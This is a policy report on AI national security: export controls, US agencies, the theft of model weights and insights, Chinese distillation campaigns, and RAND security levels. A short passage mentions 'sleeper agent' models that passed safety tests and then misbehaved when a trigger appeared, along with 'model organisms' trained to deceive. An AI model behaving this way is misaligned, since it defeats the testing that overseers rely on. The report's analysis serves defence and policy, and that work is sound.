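# National Security and Control of Frontier AI: Secrecy, Export Controls and the Case for Public Development

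## Who builds frontier AI and what governments want to protect

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a frontier laboratory is a company or public body that trains such models. Nearly all of these laboratories are companies, most of them American or Chinese. They sell their models to the public, other businesses and governments. Governments also regard the models as a matter of national security, because a model that writes good software can find the flaws in other people's software, and because armed forces and intelligence agencies have begun to rely on models. The American government mainly fears that China will steal, copy, sabotage or overtake what American companies have built. The Chinese government worries about its dependence on foreign chips and about American laboratories that work with American intelligence agencies.

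### What goes into a model

Frontier models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small processing units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. The weights start out close to random. During training, the developer's software shows the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next piece, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, code and images. The final weights come from this process, and no engineer writes them.

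Developers then train the network further on worked examples, graded answers and tasks whose solutions a computer can check, a stage called post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used, and less from size. Chips are therefore important both for making a model and for running it.

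All this takes compute, data and algorithmic insights. Compute is the processing power of specialised chips, and data is what the network learns from. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that improve models or make them cheaper to train, such as which network design to use, how to mix the data, and how to keep a failure from ruining a job that runs on thousands of chips. Some of that know-how is in published papers, some is in a company's code, and much of it is in the heads of its staff.

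These ingredients differ greatly in how hard they are to guard. Chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories. People carry insights with them. The finished weights are a file, and a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies that file and knows the model's architecture (the plan of how the units connect) can run the model without having paid to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The thief would still need chips to run the model for many users, and could not learn how to build its successor from the file alone.

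A rival may not need to steal a model's weights. It can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method known as distillation, and access as an ordinary customer may be enough to do this. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody needs to steal these weights, and the developer cannot recall them.

### Who holds what

The leading American laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with Microsoft, which trains models and rents out compute. In China the main developers are Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM), Tencent (Hunyuan) and ByteDance (Doubao). France has Mistral AI.

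Many laboratories rent much of their compute. The largest providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which usually bill by the hour for each chip, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) gives indicative shares of the world cloud infrastructure market in 2025 of 30 to 31 percent for Amazon, about 20 percent for Microsoft and about 13 percent for Google. Those shares cover every kind of cloud service, including web hosting, so they are only a rough guide to who controls AI compute. All three companies have their headquarters in the United States and data centres around the world. An American company's chips may therefore be located abroad, and a foreign customer may rent chips that it could not lawfully import.

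Fewer firms operate further up the supply chain. Nvidia alone supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the chips used to train models, according to the supply-chain study *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Factories in Taiwan make 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) share the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used beside accelerators. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and about 3,300 for three equal firms. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174 and chip-design software 2,030. The accelerator and Taiwan figures appear to rest on research published in 2021, and Amazon and Google now design their own accelerators, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even so, a few firms in a few countries dominate the supply, which is why governments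 that want to slow a rival tend to restrict chips first.

The companies in this chain also own stakes in each other. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) records that the Dutch company ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI in September 2025. ASML received about 11 percent of the company and an advisory seat on its strategic committee. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a firm that prepares training data and tests models. Because of these ties, a rule aimed at one company will probably affect several others.

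### The American agencies

Four parts of the US government come up again and again in these decisions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls. These rules forbid sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places or people without a government licence, which often comes with conditions. BIS can restrict an item because of what it is, who will receive it, or how the recipient intends to use it. The rules also cover some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US government can restrict some chips that never enter the country. Sharing controlled technology within the United States can also count as an export. If an engineer in California shows it to a foreign colleague, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country.

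The Commerce Department also houses the government's main civilian office for testing AI models. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by late October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) confirms. The office signs voluntary agreements with developers and looks for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also assesses foreign systems, such as the open-weight GLM-5.2 that Z.ai released in June 2026. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security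 Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, whose models it can test in classified environments.

The centre is small for the job. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press report carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear this will politicise the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

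The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks and defends American government ones. Its role in AI grew in June 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", partly using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out the weakness that a major developer can decline to take part. Outsiders also cannot judge the terms. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration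 had finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it.

The Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War, includes the NSA. It is relevant here mostly as a buyer of frontier AI.

### A technology the state buys

People who want the government to take charge of AI often cite the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. In the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, the US government paid for the work, owned the plants and was the only possible customer. Companies built much of the hardware for early American spaceflight, but NASA set the requirements and paid for the work.

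With frontier AI, the order is nearly reversed. Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in infrastructure. Close to a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The testing centre's $10 million is small by comparison, and Meta spent more than a thousand times as much on its share of Scale AI. Industry also helps build the government's tests. Scale AI built the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre, a set of 600 chemistry questions, after officials chose the subject.

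The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days after the June order, shows the position of the security agencies most clearly. In it he tells them to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and to develop their own where a commercial product will not do. He also tells them to speed up purchasing so that their staff no longer have to work with weaker models than the public can get, a problem the government did not have with nuclear weapons in 1945.

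Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He argues that his chips are used in video games, logistics and medical imaging, and that he recommends them to his own family, as nobody would with atomic bombs. Huang has a financial interest, since export controls would keep his chips from Chinese buyers, but he is right about the civilian uses. Those uses don't mean the state should leave the technology alone, since governments have long controlled exports of lasers, sensors and avionics, which also have ordinary customers. But they do mean that almost any restriction will affect a commercial business as well as a potential weapon, and that officials have to work with people they do not employ.

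### Denial, safety and use

"Securing" AI covers at least three aims, though officials and companies tend to speak of it as one task. Denial means keeping the technology from a rival. Safety means preventing a model from doing harm, whether through misuse or through behavior its developer did not intend. Use means that the state itself can count on having the best models. All three appear in NSPM-11, in which Trump directs the agencies to help companies guard against theft and distillation, to adopt only reliable and controllable systems, and to give security staff frontier models "without delay".

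Anthropic's model Mythos shows how the aims of safety, use and denial differ. As a safety measure, the company kept it from general release because of its skill at finding software flaws, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The NSA reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If Chinese agents stole the weights, denial would have failed, but the model would be as safe or unsafe as before.

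The aims do overlap, which is partly why people confuse them. A developer can refuse dangerous requests and watch for abuse only while the model runs on computers it controls, so a theft defeats many of the safeguards too. But they also collide:

- Denial and safety. Secrecy keeps a discovery from a rival, and equally from outside researchers who might have spotted a fault. Safety testing has its own cost in secrecy, since it gathers sensitive details about models in federal systems, and the Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may target them there.
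- Safety and use. Early in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the company's refusal to allow its models in mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic regarded these limits as part of responsible development. To the Pentagon they were a supplier's veto over lawful operations.
- Use and denial. Each new agency, contractor or network that can reach a model gives an intruder one more way in.

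Blurring them also harms diplomacy. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, criticises Anthropic for combining the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the claim that America must stay decisively ahead of China. Combining the two gives Chinese officials reason to treat every safety proposal as containment. That incentive seems real, though it is hard to know how much Chinese policy would change if American companies chose their words better.

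### From voluntary testing to state ownership

Governments can pursue these aims with very different degrees of force. From the lightest to the heaviest, the main options are:

1. Voluntary testing: developers let officials examine a model before release, and may refuse.
2. Compulsory reporting: developers must disclose such things as large computing clusters, test results or accidents.
3. Conditions and licences: developers need permission, or must meet set security standards, before they train or release certain models.
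4. Direction of operations: officials decide who gets scarce compute, where the weights are kept or which work becomes classified, while shareholders keep the company.
5. Part ownership: the state buys or receives shares.
6. Full ownership: the state takes over a company, which is nationalisation, or sets up a laboratory of its own.

A country can move down this list as well as up. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that required developers of powerful models to report safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the framework of June 2026 is voluntary.

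Public control means a government's decisive say over how a frontier model is developed, secured or released, with or without ownership. It begins somewhere around the third step but does not grow steadily from there, because a government can own part of a company without controlling it, or control it without owning any of it. The US government holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, but shares alone do not let officials decide what a company makes or whom it sells to. Similarly, ASML's 11 percent stake in Mistral AI lets it advise the company but not direct it. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model, although it owned no shares in the company. A government that is a large customer can also gain considerable control through its contracts. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can switch off or materially alter a system they depend on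 without the government's knowledge and approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

China relies heavily on this second kind of control, which an article in The Cairo Review calls steering. Officials register models, allocate compute, place government orders and give "administrative guidance", while the laboratories remain formally independent. Seizing the laboratories could drive away the engineers who make them valuable.

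The same author considers the United States to be already undergoing "soft nationalisation", in which government control grows step by step over companies that stay privately owned. The text of the June order is evidence against this, since it rules out mandatory licensing. But whether government control is growing also depends on whether companies can really refuse its requests. AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access to their models and regular consultation before major launches, and a laboratory that needs federal contracts, electricity and export permits may not feel free to refuse.

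## Estimating what a rival state could steal or copy

When a spy copies a model or a technique, the laboratory still has it, but its country loses part of its lead. An estimate of the damage therefore has to compare the rival's position after the theft with the position it would soon have reached anyway. This requires estimating, for each asset, what the rival could newly do, how many months it would otherwise have waited to get the same thing from its own engineers or a public release, and what else it would need to benefit from the theft.

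No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. The public record contains an engineer who took documents about Google's supercomputers, a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages, outsiders who reached an unreleased Anthropic model without permission, and a great deal of distillation. Anyone who rates the danger of weight theft as high is therefore reasoning from motives and weak defences.

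### Model weights

A rival that ran a stolen model on its own computers would be free of the developer's safeguards. It could query the model without limit and train it to stop refusing dangerous tasks. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes a "take and transfer" approach in which Chinese developers would distil a stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, points out that the weights also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

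A shortage of chips would hold the thief back more for some uses than for others. A terabyte of weights fits in the memory of one or two of the eight-chip servers now on the market, so a military hacking unit could manage with far less compute than a company serving millions of customers.

A stolen model gives a rival an advantage until the rival's own models are as good. In 2025 The Cipher Brief cited estimates that Chinese models were seven to ten months behind American ones, so stealing a newly released model would have saved China about that much time. But what a rival does with the model in those months may have longer effects. If hackers use it to find a way into a power company's network, they may still have access when the model is out of date.

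The absence of publicly reported thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and a company or government that does notice has reasons to keep quiet. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the defences of frontier laboratories at about the third of RAND's five security levels, which is enough against criminal gangs but not against states. If that is right, a determined intelligence service could probably steal from them, though it is not known whether one already has.

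### Unreleased internal models

Laboratories use their newest models internally for months before releasing them, and some are never sold. These unreleased models are more valuable to a rival state than released ones, which it can already rent or distil. Delaney and Acharya (2025) argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a country that wants to move from close follower to leader would have to steal models as soon as they are trained. Their example is an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, months before the company planned to release anything like it.

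The head start is roughly the time between the theft and the public release, plus the time the rival would have needed to catch up with the released version. It could be longer if the stolen model is good at AI research, because the rival could use it to build better models. Delaney and Acharya worry most about this case, and think China's energy supply and willingness to build at scale could turn such a theft into a lasting lead. A chip shortage would weaken their argument, because a rival without enough chips to run research experiments would get less out of an automated researcher than the laboratory that trained it.

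Some internal models are also more dangerous than any sold to the public. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that laboratories keep "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards, versions with extra training in hacking, and "model organisms", which researchers train to deceive or misbehave so that they can study such behaviour. A thief who took a helpful-only version would not have to remove the usual safeguards.

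*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the best-known incident, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. This reportedly happened on the day Anthropic launched the programme meant to limit the model to selected organisations. Being able to use the model is much less than having its weights, because Anthropic could cut off the group's access and leave it with only the answers it had already received. Nothing in the published account ties the group to a state, but the incident shows that a laboratory's restrictions depend on how well its contractors control access.

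Carelessness has exposed other material, which a foreign intelligence service watching for such mistakes could have obtained without breaking in. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce it, and later that month the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In July 2025 a US government employee leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to Delaney and Acharya.

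An intruder who can reach a model in development can also sabotage it. In 2024 researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed safety tests and then misbehaved when a trigger appeared. Sabotage could slow the laboratory down or spoil a model that armed forces rely on, though it gives the rival nothing to use. The damage could spread if the laboratory uses the sabotaged model to train the next one.

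### Algorithmic insights

Algorithmic insights are valuable to a thief because a good technique can improve every model a laboratory trains afterwards, and they are hard to protect because a technique may take only a few sentences to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways in which these insights can leak, including a conversation, a conference talk and a screen that a visitor can read. The experts they consulted rated human spying and lapses by staff as highly feasible routes for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to leading states.

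The most fully documented theft from a frontier laboratory is closest to this category. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the case against Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account. They described Google's own AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, began founding another, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's designs. He moved the files to his personal computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

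In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An economic espionage conviction requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of such intent or knowledge and threw out all seven espionage counts, but upheld the trade-secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.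 The State Department sanctioned Ding's business network in October, while Ding appealed, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Prosecutors proved that one Google employee, Ding, stole infrastructure secrets and planned to use them in China. They did not prove that he meant to serve the Chinese government, so the January announcement, in which an FBI official said Ding had acted "on behalf of China's government", is out of date on that point. None of the trade secrets were model weights. The convictions did not depend on whether anyone in China had built a working machine from the files. Building one would have been difficult, because a description of an advanced chip is of limited use without a factory that can make it. The case is better evidence about Google's defences, since an engineer whom the judge thought feeble was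 able to copy files for about a year.

Less is known about the other case, in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained details of how its researchers design models. Delaney and Acharya write that the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government. There has been no trial to establish what the messages contained, so outsiders can't estimate their value. Still, this is the sort of leak the RAND researchers have in mind, since staff discuss techniques in chat long before they write them up.

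### What a stolen technique is worth in months

One way to value an insight is to convert it into time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain each year. A theft can then be priced by asking how long the field would normally take to make the same gain:

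months of progress = halving time × log₂(efficiency gain)

A rival might steal techniques that cut the compute needed for a given result to a quarter. That is two halvings, or 16 months of progress at eight months per halving.

The answer depends heavily on the halving time, and the RAND figure rests on data that stop in 2023. Progress may have sped up since then. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, where they used to take eight. That measures what models can do and not how much compute they need, so it can't simply replace the older number, but it is a reason to try several values:

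| Efficiency gain from the stolen techniques | Halving time of 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Fourfold | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| Tenfold | 13 months | 27 months | 40 months |

The faster the field moves, the less time a given technique is worth, because the rival would have found an equivalent sooner.

Even with the right halving time, 16 months is closer to an upper bound than a forecast. It assumes the rival had none of the techniques. If its own engineers had found half of them, worth a twofold gain, the theft would save eight months. It also assumes the techniques would otherwise have stayed secret. If the laboratory was going to publish them in four months, or a departing employee was going to take them to a competitor by then, the theft would save only about four months.

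How much a rival gains from stolen techniques also depends on its chips and staff. A fourfold gain in efficiency has the same effect as four times the compute, so a country with a tenth of the leader's compute would have the equivalent of four tenths and still be behind. Techniques tuned for one kind of chip may work badly on another, which matters for Chinese laboratories moving to domestic designs. A written description of a technique also leaves out much of what its inventors know, such as which settings fail at large scale. A rival without experienced staff would have to learn this through expensive trial and error.

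The calculation can also give too low an estimate. It treats every insight as a way to do with less compute what the rival could already do with more, but some insights make new abilities possible. The data also mostly predate the recent shift towards post-training, where many of the most valuable secrets now probably are. The method is therefore better for ranking secrets by how much protection they deserve than for predicting when a rival will catch up.

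### Distillation through ordinary access

Distillation requires no break-in. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the one that learns from it the student. When the teacher belongs to another company, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The developer gets access to the teacher. Anthropic does not serve customers in China, so a Chinese developer may open accounts under false details or buy access through "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass on requests and hide where they came from.
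2. Engineers prepare a large number of questions and tasks in areas where the student is weak, such as programming or legal work.
3. Software sends these to the teacher and stores the answers. The most useful answers include the reasoning. Laboratories often hide a model's full reasoning, so engineers may ask the teacher to imagine and describe the steps behind an answer it has already given.
4. Software discards bad answers, for instance by running the teacher's programs to see if they work.
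5. The student trains on the remaining answers as it would on any other text, which makes it more likely to answer as the teacher did.
6. Engineers test the student, see where it still falls short, and collect more data. They can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and reward the good ones.

A thief with the teacher's weights could do this better, because they could compute the teacher's probability for every possible next piece of text, while a customer normally sees only the piece the model outputs.

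Distillation is a cheap way to copy particular skills from one model to another. Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation who analysed more than 60 Chinese military papers on the subject, thinks the reasoning is the most valuable thing to copy, since getting a model to produce the right answer is comparatively easy. TechRadar, which reports Cheung's view, adds that distillation gets around US export controls because someone else has already paid for the expensive part. This is only partly true, because the model being trained must already be capable, and building such a model still takes data, engineers and a lot of chips.

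A model trained by distillation keeps what it learned from the stronger model, but the stronger model's owner soon releases a better one, which the developer must then distil in turn. A developer that relies on distillation can therefore stay close behind the leaders, but only while it has access to their models.

### The evidence against Chinese developers

The laboratories alleged distillation before the US government set out its case in detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so a laboratory has to look for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of running the largest such campaign.

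In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, made the same accusation in a memo. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the advisory in detail. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They accuse Moonshot, for example, of using Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and MiniMax of redirecting its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

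The agencies also call DeepSeek's claim to have trained its V3 model for $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 the following month. Most of the American models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after that, so they can only have helped with later versions. The case against the original V3 would have to rest mainly on the older GPT-4 models, and the agencies give no cost estimate of their own.

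They are more careful about the Chinese state. They write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying officials ordered them, and SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence of state direction. Separately, a Reuters review carried by MyJoyOnline found that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army use distillation widely. One of its examples, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), is a cyberwarfare unit that distilled GPT-3.5. That model dates from 2022, so the example is better evidence of the army's intentions than of its access to frontier models.

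The agencies suggest that laboratories give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them, so that the distillers don't switch to another account. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers and have no way to know.

### The replies, and how much distillation explains

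A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has pointed to the irony that Anthropic trained its own models on huge amounts of internet data without asking permission.

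Nobody in the dispute denies that distillation is a normal technique. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate", and laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. It is not inherently illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. The complaint is about fake accounts, evasion of regional limits and breaches of the terms of service.

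It is harder to estimate how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The Next Web reports that the American agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build their models. It could instead be one cause among several, alongside the companies' own research and engineering.

The amounts of data suggest that Chinese laboratories built their base models largely by means other than copying. If each of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted contained a thousand tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens. Developers now train a large base model on more than ten trillion, so the copied text would be under 0.2 percent of that, and still under 2 percent if the exchanges were ten times as long. Copying could still matter in post-training, which uses much less data and has a large effect on how well a model reasons and writes software, the skills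 the agencies say the companies wanted.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios' argument that models built this way rest on "fragile foundations". Benchmarks so far give his argument little support. In July 2026, DW reported that Kimi K3 rivalled Claude Fable 5 on key tests and beat it on some. K3 could still be weaker on unfamiliar work, since it may have been trained on questions similar to those in the benchmarks. But a model that only imitated another would rarely overtake it, so K3's results suggest that Moonshot also has good engineers and techniques of its own. If so, shutting off its access to American models would slow the company down but not stop it.

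## Choosing a security level for models and research

It is sensible to choose a security level for each asset separately. Protecting everything against the world's best spies would make a laboratory's research very slow, but with only the security of an ordinary software company, it could lose its best work to any capable intelligence service. For each asset, the decision-maker identifies the strongest attacker to be stopped, determines the level of security this requires, and then decides whether the benefits of that protection outweigh its drawbacks.

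The usual scale for security levels comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which deals with the theft of weights. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to algorithmic insights. Both teams work out what it would take to keep a given asset from a given attacker, and leave decisions about what to protect, and how strongly, to people who know what the asset is worth.

### Five attackers and five levels

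The scale ranks attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and each security level should stop attackers of the same rank.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Some of what the laboratory adds to protect weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
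| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
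| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A network with no outside connection; eight layers |

Each level includes all the measures below it. RAND says that an SL4 system should "likely" stop most of the operations it faces, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim this of an SL5 system. The most capable states can each mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. A laboratory therefore needs SL5 only for something that a foreign government would rank among its top targets.

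To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies and six of them government security specialists. The researchers listed 38 attack routes in nine classes. Attackers can:

- run their own code on the laboratory's machines
- steal or misuse passwords and other credentials
- defeat the system that checks those credentials
- go round that system, for instance through a forgotten copy of the data
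- exploit weaknesses peculiar to AI software
- eavesdrop, or reach networks that are supposed to be isolated
- get into the building
- tamper with suppliers
- recruit, place or blackmail staff

The experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each route was for each kind of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company. RAND then generally put each defence in the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the route it blocks. Eight of the routes were probably infeasible for the three weaker kinds of attacker but feasible for states, so a laboratory with good defences against criminals may never have considered them. A laboratory also can't make up for weak defences against one class of route by spending more on another, since even excellent software security doesn't stop an attacker from bribing a technician.

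The scores are opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which some insisted on and others called unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suspects that it underestimates state attackers, because the public record omits undiscovered operations. Its scale also covers only theft, and a saboteur may want quite different access.

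A further problem has grown since 2024: the scale measures attackers in people and money, but AI is changing what a given number of people can do. In *Security*, a talk on securing data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. If ten criminals with good models can do what once took a hundred specialists, a laboratory could slip from SL3 to SL2 without changing its defences, because the levels depend on which attackers those defences stop.

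### Levels for what researchers know

Insights are more scattered than weights, so they can leak in more ways. Of the 44 routes that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified, 38 come from the study of weights and six, mostly involving surveillance or people, are new. They then defined five security levels for insights against the same five attackers.

The measures for protecting insights add to those for protecting weights, but a laboratory can aim for a different level for each. It might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks spies are more interested in the weights.

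The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up sensitive knowledge so that each person has only the part their work requires. It gets stricter with each level:

- Level 2: teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it, without formal rules.
- Level 3: the laboratory sets up named compartments with membership lists and their own confidentiality agreements, labels its documents, and monitors what passes between compartments.
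- Level 4: each compartment has its own encryption, so that even a planted employee gets one area of research and not the whole set.
- Level 5: nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and each compartment buys its equipment through separate suppliers.

A laboratory can't compartmentalise every insight, so it has to decide which ones are worth the trouble. The researchers suggest considering how complicated the insight is, how many staff need it, whether outsiders could infer it from the finished product, and how soon someone else will find it, which is the estimate in months from the previous section. Valuable insights are no easier to protect than others. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Someone could have leaked that mechanism in a phone call.

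The report's evidence comes from a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and from follow-up interviews. Twenty experts took part, half of them remotely. They answered yes or no to whether each attacker could use each route, and the researchers converted the answers into five-point scores to look for places where attackers' capabilities exceeded the defences. Most participants worked in security and only one had expertise in AI research, which is a weakness because the sharpest disputes were about measures that slow researchers down. Experts from ordinary cybersecurity also questioned whether soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential. The report doesn't rank the measures within a level, so a laboratory with a limited budget has to decide for itself which to adopt first.

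### Limiting outgoing data

One SL4 measure shows clearly why weights and insights need different protection. Engineers can put a device on the line out of the data centre that physically cannot send more than a fixed amount of data each day. The time a thief needs to copy a model over that line is then

time = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An intruder could copy it over an ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second in about 62 hours. If transfers were capped at 10 gigabytes a day, copying it would take 280 days.

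If a limit on outgoing data makes copying the weights take nine months, the defenders have nine months to notice the theft. Even if they never do, the thief gets a nine-month-old model, which is of little use to a rival that is only about nine months behind. The limit has to be in hardware, because an intruder who controls the laboratory's software could switch off a limit set there. It must also apply to all outgoing connections combined. The designers need a safety margin, because a thief who first compressed the weights to half a byte each would finish in 140 days.

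The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused almost no inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and would ruin legitimate use. Both could be right, because a limit suits an unreleased model better than one sold to the public. At roughly four bytes per token, 10 gigabytes a day allows about 2.5 billion tokens of text, which is plenty for a few thousand researchers. A public service that sent ten million people a thousand tokens each per day would need four times as much.

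It also does not prevent distillation. The exchanges Anthropic complained about, estimated earlier at 16 billion tokens, come to about 64 gigabytes, which could be sent within a week without exceeding the limit.

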